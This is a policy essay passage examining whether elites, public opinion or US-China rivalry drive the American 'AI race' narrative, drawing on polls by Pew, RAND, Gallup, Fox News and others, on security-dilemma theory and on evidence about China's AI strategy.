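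A poll for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, more directly challenges the idea that the public demanded a race. In *What Americans Think About American Power Today*, Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026) asked 1,500 adults in late 2025 how their lives would change if China gained more power than the United States. While 62% expected their lives not to get worse, including 54% who expected no change, only 14% expected them to get much worse. Most Americans don't seem to expect lasting harm to themselves from falling behind. Confidence in winning doesn't explain this, since 63% thought China had the advantage in technology, and 47% thought it had already overtaken the United States in power and influence or would within five years.

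Chivvis and colleagues doubt that the public would bear large costs to stay ahead of China. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey question was about people's own lives and about power in general, not AI. Three-quarters of respondents said American power and influence mattered to them. People may also support a policy because they think it helps the country, even if they expect no benefit themselves. Kertzer and colleagues found some evidence of this in a study of trade, where news seemed to change people's opinions by changing their view of the national economy rather than of their own finances.

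The timing also fits poorly with the bottom-up view. The Trump administration made winning the race its official goal in 2025, while public hostility to China was falling. If leaders were following public opinion, they should have become less interested in a race.

Politicians may be responding to the share of people who dislike China, which is still 71%. They may also care most about the voters who feel strongly. Among Republicans aged 50 and over, 55% call China an enemy, compared with 32% of younger Republicans, and older people are more likely to vote in primaries. Third Way's memo reported that voters wanted more cooperation, but it still advised Democrats to be tough because the party had a reputation for weakness. Politicians could continue to fear that reputation even after the public mood behind it has changed.

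Trump's policy towards China has softened in some ways along with public opinion, as his approval of chip sales shows. Chivvis and colleagues suggest that he may sense he has the "political space" to present China as less of a threat than in his first term. But he may have led his supporters' opinion rather than followed it. The share of Republicans who call China an enemy fell from 59% in spring 2024 to 45% in spring 2025, soon after he returned to office. Among Democrats it fell from 22% to 14% over the following year, which is harder to explain as voters following a leader.

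### From disliking China to wanting an AI race

A person can dislike China and still reject all four claims that make up the race story, or accept them but think a lead isn't worth the risks. In the early 1980s, most Americans disliked the Soviet Union, and most also supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons.

YouGov's respondents made similar distinctions. 54% called China unfriendly or an enemy, but many more people wanted a closer relationship than a more distant one. 53% said American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies and 10% said they should, while 39% were willing to share medical research. This suggests that people are especially wary of China when it comes to AI. But someone could oppose sharing AI research because she thinks the technology is dangerous, without wanting to speed that research up.

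In Third Way's survey, voters' priorities for a tough policy on China were to protect jobs and supply chains and to crack down on intellectual property theft and unfair trade. Their main worries were cyberattacks and economic dependence. A politician can present an AI race as the answer to some of these concerns, but voters who want protection from Chinese competition because they fear for their jobs may not support a technology that could replace them.

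Dislike of China therefore explains why the race narrative is easy to sell better than it explains why anyone began selling it.

### Limits on what leaders can say

Even if public attitudes don't create demand for any particular policy, they may rule some out. A president who proposed giving America's best AI models to Beijing would be in trouble with voters of both parties. But he could tighten or loosen chip export controls and claim either way to be beating China, so we can't predict from public opinion whether Anthropic or Nvidia will get its way.

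This weaker version of the view fits the evidence better, but public opinion may limit leaders only loosely. Baum and Potter (2019) argue in *Media, Public Opinion, and Foreign Policy in the Age of Trump* that democratic publics have always struggled to constrain their leaders on foreign policy because leaders know more than the public. This knowledge gap is probably wider for AI, where even officials depend on companies for much of their information.

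Leaders may also misjudge what the public will accept. Kertzer and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The elites systematically overestimated how isolationist the public was. The study wasn't about AI, but a similar mistake could lead a president to avoid an agreement with China for fear of a backlash that would never come.

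### What the view predicts

If attitudes to China drive the race narrative, polls about AI should closely resemble polls about China. Support for beating China in AI should be highest among older Republicans and lowest among younger Democrats, and it should have weakened since 2024. It should be about as high among people who hardly follow politics as among those who follow it closely, whereas Zaller's model predicts more support in the second group. Mentioning China in a poll question should also make people more likely to favour fast AI development, even if they have heard little about a race.

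The view also predicts that candidates will talk about the race in advertisements and debates, especially in close contests, and will drop the subject if it stops helping them. Companies have reason to warn officials about China whether or not voters care, so if talk of a race appeared mostly in hearings and policy submissions, that would be evidence against the view. The chip controls of 2022 already count against it, because Biden's officials did little to promote them to voters, although few voters were thinking about advanced AI then. The midterm elections of November 2026 are a fairer test, because many voters now have opinions about AI, and candidates who think voters want a race have good reason to promise one.

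## Two other views: state rivalry drives both, and public influence grows with attention

American leaders and the American public may both have come to believe in an AI race by watching China, without either group having to persuade the other. On this view, two powers that can't verify each other's intentions would compete over AI whatever their companies or voters said, and the race narrative is just how Americans describe that competition. Another possibility is that elites make the decisions while few people are paying attention, and voters constrain them once AI becomes a public issue.

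### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race that neither wanted, even if each only wants to protect itself. John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. When one state arms out of fear, its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry and buys more weapons, which leaves both poorer and no safer. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

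AI seems to meet both conditions. The same data centre can train a model for medical research or one for breaking into computer networks. Anthropic's Mythos model is very good at finding flaws in software. In discussing the model, an analyst cited by Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* argues that an attacker needs to find one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore disagree about which is ahead, and each may fear that the other will suddenly gain a large lead.

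Chips are an example of the cycle. In 2022, the United States introduced chip controls and committed $52 billion to expanding domestic chip production. China set up a $47.5 billion chip fund in 2024 and is directing investment to state-backed firms such as Huawei to reduce its dependence on others, according to Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony*. Washington can see these moves, and Beijing the American controls, as preparation for a long contest. But China has had national chip funds since 2014, so the latest one was not simply a response to the United States.

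States can escape the dilemma through agreements that each side can check, but agreements on AI are hard to check. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement. Even if one had, an inspector would struggle to tell an officer who makes decisions from one who approves whatever the machine recommends. Limits on AI development would also become much harder to monitor if, as Rendall and colleagues expect, better algorithms eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

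Ferguson thinks Beijing has good reason to be afraid, because the United States will probably reach AGI first. In May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it presented as protection against authoritarian governments. A Chinese official could easily see that as a plan for domination. Ferguson worries that China might act before the gap grows, perhaps by asserting a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports as a step towards controlling the island's chip factories. However, most of his evidence concerns what Xi could reasonably conclude rather than what Xi has concluded. The Chinese official he quotes, state security chief Chen Yixin, sounded more concerned with guarding against a threat than with racing when he called for research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets.

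The security dilemma also can't explain by itself why Americans fear China in particular. American officials can't be sure what French or Israeli developers intend either, but they don't talk about beating them. People first have to judge that China is hostile and that AI could be decisive, and companies, officials and public attitudes may all influence those judgements. American fear also doesn't seem to follow Chinese capabilities closely. Qian notes that Chinese models consistently trailed American ones over the previous year, while people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up. A defender of the rivalry view could reply that uncertainty is enough to cause fear, and that a rival's published test scores don't remove that uncertainty.

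### Is China racing to AGI?

Two states can be rivals without racing to AGI, so the race narrative needs more evidence than the rivalry view does. China's official plans provide little of that evidence. The AI+ Initiative leaves out AGI and aims to spread AI through the economy. Transformer describes the initiative's most urgent priorities as growth and demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses rather than a goal to reach first. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that no single country can win.

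The Chinese government's actions mostly fit these plans. It has not pooled the country's computing power into one project, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state attempt at AGI. Most of China's leading models are also free for anyone to download, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that expected AI to bring it lasting dominance would probably not let companies give their best work to its rival. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes Chinese officials as focused on AI that people use throughout the economy and that the state can monitor and steer.

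Chinese company leaders sound much more like their American counterparts. Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025 (CSET, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025). By late 2026 others were talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives AI research, and which believers in a lasting lead are counting on. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls it a critical path to AGI but warns that it creates new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). Researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies have published a report on the subject, "The Last AI Built by Humans" (described in CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

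These people may still not believe in the race as many Americans imagine it. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not artificial superintelligence. A company that expects only human-level AI has reason to build it soon, but less reason to think that whoever builds it first will dominate permanently. This is one observer's impression, and Alibaba is an obvious exception.

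The Communist Party has at least encountered the idea of AI that rapidly improves itself. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that the article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Earlier that year, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which the scientist Zeng Yi argued that safety should come first. Neither article proves much about what the government is doing, since state media can publish warnings while the state races. But both suggest that some people in China's establishment see a reason for caution.

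### Choice or lack of chips

Chinese developers may be concentrating on cheap and practical AI because they lack the computing power for anything else. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI of where the world's new AI computing power went between 2022 and June 2026. The United States received about 72% and China less than 10%. In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78%. China received about 18% of the chips, but they were weaker on average.

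Investment is similarly lopsided. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation of public reporting, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on capital investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The private investment figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out much of the Chinese state's money. The computing figures may exaggerate it too, since Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them, but no plausible correction would make the two countries equal.

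The gap between their models is smaller. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in The Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Heffernan cites an Institute for Progress analysis, which found that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover about half of that through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, which can keep them close but doesn't put them ahead.

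One reading is that China has chosen widespread use of AI over AGI. Its planners want growth from factories, hospitals and robots, and several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models lead to AGI. Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, and a government that agreed with him would see little point in copying American spending. Another reading is that China would race if it had the chips. Brookings attributes China's approach partly to necessity, since export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible to match American companies on computing power. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, describes Chinese developers as already trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. Wang used to think China was better placed to win in the long run if it could solve its chip problem, because it has the electricity,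 the researchers and the ability to build quickly. He has since become more doubtful, partly because the gap in computing power keeps widening.

China's response to easier access to chips can help us choose between these readings. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government desperate to reach AGI within a few years would have bought every chip it could. But a government preparing for a longer race might also limit imports, because Washington could stop the sales at any time. The episode is therefore good evidence that China isn't rushing to reach AGI, but only weak evidence against a longer effort. Most likely, the state is pursuing wide use of AI while some Chinese companies pursue AGI as far as their chips allow, though the state's priorities could change.

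### How a false belief could start a race

Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. This is a stag hunt, so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If Washington thinks there is an 80% chance that China will hold back, holding back is worth 3.2 on average (80% of 4) and racing is worth 2.8 (80% of 3 plus 20% of 2). Now suppose a wave of articles about a secret Chinese project lowers that estimate to 60%. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Washington races, even though China has done nothing new. Beijing sees this and races too, because 2 is better than 0. The articles were false when they were published, but China's decision to race now makes them seem correct.

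The strictest version of the rivalry view treats the AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. On this view, false beliefs matter less, and the race narrative is harmless because both sides would race anyway. People who call the narrative dangerous are assuming something closer to a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to.

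Transformer gives a small example of how American talk could affect China. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. But so far Beijing hasn't visibly answered with a race of its own. The cautious line in its five-year plan came eight months after the Action Plan.

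### Latent opinion

The political scientist V. O. Key described how voters could influence decisions they don't have an opinion about yet. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), he argued that politicians worry about latent opinion, meaning what voters may come to think once an opponent or a disaster draws their attention to a decision.

A senator may have to vote on whether to override state AI laws when few of her constituents have heard of the question. A poll would be of little use to her, so she thinks about the advertisements her opponent could run in the next election. One might accuse her of letting China win, and another of letting AI companies do what they liked to people's children. If she fears the second more, she votes against the override, and the public has influenced the law even though most people haven't heard of it.

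This complicates the claim that elites are free to decide while an issue is obscure. They may be free only within the limits they expect voters to set, and they may misjudge those limits. The idea is also hard to test, because almost any vote a politician casts fits some guess about how voters will react later. Researchers would need evidence of what politicians expected at the time, such as private polling, memos or an effort to hide the decision. Nobody has shown, for example, that Biden's officials worried about how voters would react to the 2022 chip controls.

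### The thermostat

Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model explains what may happen once people notice. In a 1995 article, "The Public as Thermostat", he studied American attitudes to government spending and found that support for more spending tended to fall when spending rose. People behaved as if they had a preferred level in mind, asking for more when policy was below it and less when it was above. In the model's simplest form, the demand for more of a policy is the preferred level minus the actual level.

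An invented scale for AI policy runs from 0, where the government is stopping AI development, to 100, where it is speeding development up as much as it can. The average voter prefers 50. Policy starts at 40 and then jumps to 70. The model assumes that people notice such changes, but the example also shows what happens if they notice only a tenth of this one.

| Situation | Preferred | Actual | Perceived | Demand for faster AI |
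|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 50 | 40 | 40 | +10 |
| After it, few people notice | 50 | 70 | 43 | +7 |
| After it, everyone notices | 50 | 70 | 70 | −20 |

The public goes from wanting faster AI to wanting slower AI, although nobody has changed their mind about the right speed. A turn against acceleration therefore doesn't prove that earlier polls were wrong or that voters have rejected a view leaders once persuaded them to hold. The model also predicts that if the government slowed AI down too much, for example to a policy level of 30, voters who noticed would again want faster AI.

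AI fits the model less well than a budget does. Higher defence spending is clearly an increase, but selling chips to China could count as speeding up AI or as slowing America's part of it. Companies also set much of the pace of AI development, so a voter may be reacting to a data centre rather than to a federal policy. The public's preferred level can also change, and might rise after a frightening Chinese breakthrough or fall after a serious accident.

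Public attention may come too late to change much. Voters can replace a senator more easily than they can undo a finished data centre or recover chips already sent abroad. And if rival politicians or companies made AI a public issue, some of what looks like the public constraining elites is one group of elites using voters against another. Even so, Ferguson, who considers the superpower contest the most serious danger of AI, lists the public backlash, but not American regulation, among nine constraints on the race.

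### What the four views predict

Some results will fit more than one of the four views. If Americans respond to warnings about China no matter who delivers them, that supports both the rivalry view and the public-attitudes view. Policy decisions can help distinguish these two, because under the rivalry view leaders should keep competing even when voters object. Under both the attention view and the elite-driven view, elites should get their way at first, so only decisions made after the public starts paying attention to AI can distinguish them.

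| View | Timing | Experiments | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and officials created the narrative | Race talk comes before public demand for a race | Race messages change opinion, especially from trusted leaders | Follows influential groups even when most voters disagree |
| Public attitudes drive it | Distrust of China comes first, and race talk rises and falls with it | Mentioning China raises support for faster AI, whoever is speaking | Follows the majority |
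| State rivalry drives both | Leaders and the public shift together after events in China | News about Chinese AI matters more than who delivers it | Follows fear of China's capabilities, whatever voters want |
| Public influence grows with attention | Elites act first, and voters push back once they notice | Messages work best while AI is unfamiliar | Follows elites at first, then moves towards voters as AI becomes salient |

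## What Americans say when asked about competing with China

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but most also want developers to be careful, even if that slows them down. Whether a poll appears to support racing depends largely on how the pollster worded the question, so politicians can cite real polls for or against it.

### How much Americans value a lead

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. In the results, 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important (*Topline questionnaire*, 2026). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 adults rated a similar goal from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest); 37% chose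 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the successor to Eric Schmidt's AI commission, 79% of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

The RAND and Pew results are closer than they look, because someone who chose 6 on RAND's scale would probably have told Pew that a lead was somewhat important. Including the people who gave Pew that answer brings its figure to 77%. So roughly three-quarters of Americans see some value in a lead, but only about four in ten feel strongly about it.

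RAND says the public's answer to whether AI is a must-win competition is "a resounding yes", and that Americans appear to agree that winning should be a top national priority. But its respondents didn't compare a lead in AI with any other goal, so their answers can't show how high a priority it is.

In September 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked adults to rate the importance of several goals for the government's AI policy. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation. Slightly fewer said it about competing with China, which came last among the goals in the article. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too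 fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

Older people care most about a lead. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over call it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older people are also more hostile to China, at least among Republicans, which fits the view that attitudes to China drive the story of a race. But older people also tend to follow politics more closely, so the same pattern would fit John Zaller's model, in which attentive people absorb a message that both parties send.

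RAND's survey separates these explanations a little better. People who said they were more familiar with AI also rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. But familiarity made little difference to how much they would mind China leading. RAND concludes that this worry comes from broader attitudes to China rather than from fears about AI, which supports the bottom-up view. People familiar with AI could want a lead because they also absorb what leaders say about it, though RAND's explanation is that they see more promise in the technology. The survey measured familiarity with applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, not attention to politics, so it can't test Zaller's model directly.

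### Which country Americans think is ahead

Pew found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI than the United States, while 12% think the United States is ahead. Another 18% say the two countries are about equal, and 33% are not sure. Dan Wang estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 34% said the United States was keeping pace with other countries, 22% said it was falling behind, and 12% said it was moving ahead.

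Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% of respondents in the same survey were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. In 1965, nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space.

Pew found that more women than men say China is ahead (41% against 31%), but fewer women call an American lead extremely or very important (36% against 50%). This is some evidence against the simplest form of the rivalry view, in which the public wants to race because it sees China pulling ahead. If that view were right, people who think China is ahead should care most about an American lead. The evidence is limited because averages for large groups can't show how an individual's belief about who is ahead relates to how much that person cares about a lead.

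### Polls that force a choice

When pollsters make Americans choose between speed and caution, more people usually choose caution. But many of the polls' sponsors have a stake in the answer, and they word the choice in different ways.

SCSP exists to help the United States compete with China, so it presumably wanted to find support for moving quickly. Fox News polls voters for its own coverage. Change Research, which sells access to its polling data, surveyed voters in April 2026, and its head of product presented the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Napolitan News Service produced its *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) for paying members. TechNet, a technology industry group, presents the findings of its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) as support for a single national AI policy, which would spare its members from following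 different state laws.

Two of the polls date from 2024. TIME published one by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI. The research firm Public First conducted the other. Its report, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), has a foreword by the director of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, who wants policymakers to build public support for keeping America at the frontier.

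The table shortens each question's wording but keeps the choice the pollster offered. The first five polls asked people to rate one goal or worry, and the rest made them choose.

| Sponsor or source | Date | Sample | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
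| RAND | Spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is US world leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or higher |
| Gallup and SCSP, in Vigers and Lall | 2025 | US adults | Is it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries? | 79% important |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | September 2026 | US adults | How important is it for the government to compete with countries like China on AI? | Slightly under half extremely or very |
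| TechNet | November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | Would it concern you if adversaries like China were winning the AI race? | 69% concerned |
| Gallup and SCSP, in Vigers and Lall | 2025 | US adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Fox News | December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
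| Change Research, in Swartz | April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China, or not? | Majority for stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service | March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Which is the bigger risk: light regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead? | 43% light regulation, 33% strict regulation, 23% not sure |
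| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first? | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans careful |
| Public First, in Dupont and colleagues | Published May 2024 | US adults | Develop AI rapidly to stay at the frontier, or responsibly even if that means slowing down and letting countries like China lead? | 43% frontier, 35% responsible |

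### Why people want both

Gallup found that 79% of Americans value a US lead in AI and 80% prefer safety rules to speed, so at least 59% must have given both answers. In a more recent Quinnipiac University poll, 81% put safety above staying ahead in innovation and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, so at least half must have said both. The Quinnipiac figures come from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report from autumn 2026.

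People can reasonably want a lead and still think it isn't worth an accident. They may also doubt that faster AI would do them much good, because many distrust both the technology and the people making it. In Gallup's survey, six in ten Americans distrusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. Only 30% of those who favoured safety rules trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who favoured speed. In Quinnipiac's survey, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

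Public First asked people to explain their choices. One man who favored speed wrote, "Don't want China ahead in anything". A Republican on the other side said he saw China as a threat, but thought "we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but the most common preference was to slow AI down. Both views make sense together if people think China is well behind, but few Americans told Pew that the United States was ahead. They also make sense together if people expect China to slow down too. Many respondents may not have considered whether their answers were compatible.

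### Wordings that reverse the balance

Public First's question produces the most support for speed, and it mentions a downside only for caution. In its wording, responsible development means slowing down and letting China lead, while rapid development gives America the world's most powerful systems, apparently without any danger. Gallup's question includes a downside for both options, slower progress for caution and weaker safety rules for speed.

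The question about the bigger risk falls between the two. It presents a danger on each side, but the danger of strict rules is only that they "might" let China lead, and respondents favor caution by ten points. Change Research also described losing the lead as possible, not certain. Pollsters who describe that loss as certain are asking people to give up much more for safety.

Opinion is unlikely to have changed enough between the two polls to explain the difference. Public First's poll is older, but the AI Policy Institute ran its own in late June 2024, only weeks after Public First published its report, and 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The Institute described this approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried about China had a reason to choose it. Public First used foreign enemies to make the opposite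 option more attractive.

Polls still produced different results in autumn 2026. Quinnipiac found that 81% of respondents favored safety over staying ahead. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll in which Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

Mentioning China doesn't seem to be enough to make most Americans favor moving faster on AI. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said companies should take their time and get AI right, while 23% said they should move fast and risk mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Fox News got almost the same split later that year with a question that presented speed as a way to stay ahead of China. The polls differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but Fox should have found more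 support for speed if mentioning China had a large effect by itself.

America's New Majority Project, which sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", did find an effect when it raised the threat more directly. In an undated poll, apparently from a few years ago, 66% of Americans favoured policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% favoured rapid development. After the pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell to 50%, still ahead of support for rapid development, which rose to 33%. The bottom-up view predicts this shift, though some people may have changed their answer because they were asked the same question twice and thought they were expected to. Under the heading "How to use this data", the project notes that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions.

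How pollsters describe the alternative to racing can matter even more. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that America should build more data centres to create jobs and stay competitive with China. Both criticised technology companies. The reply that allowed construction to continue, with protection for consumers and the environment and with the companies paying their fair share, scored a net +44, while the reply that called for slowing or stopping construction scored only +4.

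The AI Policy Institute offered a similar compromise in its 2024 poll. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to impose safety restrictions and tests that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted to build such systems as fast as possible to beat China. The first option promises both safety and American control, so it is likely to attract people who want either. Daniel Colson, the Institute's director, described the public as wanting "some third way" between stopping AI and giving the industry free rein. He may be right, but offering voters a third way doesn't show what they would give up if it were impossible.

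### What the sponsors leave out

The sponsors' interests show most clearly in the questions they choose. In another TechNet question, 69% of voters worried that faster progress on AI abroad could endanger the United States. The wording suggests that other countries may be ahead, and the question doesn't cover what voters would accept in order to catch up. The 69% can therefore include people who are concerned about China and also want strict AI laws.

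Groups that want more regulation have done something similar. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members' work is threatened by AI, commissioned a poll in 2026. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more respondents supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But this doesn't show that they would give up leading China to get guardrails or copyright protection.

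The AI Policy Institute has tested the race argument more directly than most sponsors. In 2023 it asked Americans about the "better us than China" claim in five different questions, and Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that most people rejected it each time. The Institute has a clear interest in that result. But SCSP, which has the opposite interest, sponsored the Gallup survey that found 80% support for safety rules, and Fox News found similar support for a careful approach. Safety campaigners' questions are therefore unlikely to have created the preference for caution. It is much less certain that Americans would still prefer caution if the US definitely lost to China.

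### How much settled opinion there is

A third of Americans told Pew they weren't sure whether China or the United States was more advanced in AI. Almost as many (32%) told Gallup they weren't sure how their country was doing. In Pew's survey, 38% of people who don't use AI chatbots were unsure, compared with 28% of those who do. Many people seem not to have followed the race closely enough to have an opinion on who is winning.

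Only 11% of Gallup's respondents were unsure whether to put safety rules or speed first. But when the choice included China taking the lead, 23% told Napolitan News Service they weren't sure, and about 22% picked neither side in Public First's poll. These polls show leaders a fairly clear public preference for careful development, but much less about how much of a lead the public would give up for it.

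Polls that don't offer a "not sure" option can hide how many people are unsure. In Pew Research Center's February survey, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly, and 16% weren't sure. AP-NORC asked a similar question in September, and its three answers added up to 99%, so it recorded hardly anyone as having no opinion. The share who said too fast was almost the same, at 64%, but "about right" was higher at 27%, and "too slowly" at 8%. Opinion could have changed in seven months, but it looks as if unsure people mostly chose one of those last two answers when they had to pick. If so, some of the people who seem content with AI's pace have no real opinion about it, unlike the majority who say it is moving too fast.

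People who are unsure how to answer one question can still have relevant attitudes. Kertzer and Zeitzoff argued that, on foreign policy in general, people can know few facts and still have principles. A woman who can't say which country has the better models may be certain that she distrusts China, or that she doesn't want a machine to make decisions about her children. These attitudes can limit what politicians do, but politicians can't learn from them whether to sell Nvidia's chips to China.

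Opinions about AI itself can also change quickly. In July 2025, Napolitan News Service found that 48% of voters thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 28% thought they were bad. By March 2026, the two groups were equal at 39%. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2025) described Americans as "still forming their views", although a plurality already preferred more regulation.

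People may still want both an American lead and caution as they learn more about AI. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that 68% of adults now call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. RAND found that people more familiar with AI attach more importance to American leadership. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that people who know more about what AI can currently do are more likely to support stronger regulation. If both findings hold, the group that wants both a lead and caution could grow as more people learn about AI, and politicians could still appeal to either wish.

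### Would Americans accept an agreement to slow down?

Change Research found majority support for stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Unless they object to dealing with Beijing at all, these supporters should be more willing to accept such rules if China adopted them too, because the US would not have to give up its position. So a majority might well support a mutual slowdown. This is an inference, because there is little direct evidence on support for a US-China slowdown. Most pollsters have instead asked about slowing down in general, cooperating with China on other matters, or coordinating on AI with unnamed countries.

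In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of respondents wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, and another 47% wanted to slow it down for the same reason. Only 14% wanted to continue at the current pace, and 5% wanted to speed up.

Americans also like the idea of cooperating with China. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) covers a June 2025 survey by the Committee of 100, a civic group of prominent Chinese Americans that works for better relations between the two countries. It reports fairly broad support for more cooperation on diplomatic issues and on policies that affect both countries. Most voters in Third Way's survey agreed. Even American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants tighter chip controls, found in *Disfavored Nation* (2026) that 59% of Americans saw the past opening of trade with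 China as mostly positive, although they regarded China as a rival or adversary.

On AI, Americans are less eager to involve other countries. In May 2026, Fox News asked registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% preferred coordination and 49% independence, with Democrats and Republicans leaning in opposite directions. The question didn't specify which countries, so some of those who chose coordination may have been thinking of Britain or Japan. When Gallup asked about developing AI with allies and friendly countries, 42% wanted a broad coalition, 19% wanted a smaller group of close allies, and 14% wanted America to work alone. None of those options included China, and in YouGov's May poll most Americans opposed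 sharing AI research with Chinese companies.

A mutual slowdown is different from joint development, however. An agreement to slow down would require both governments to limit what their own companies build and to let someone check that the limits are followed, but it wouldn't require American companies to share research with anyone.

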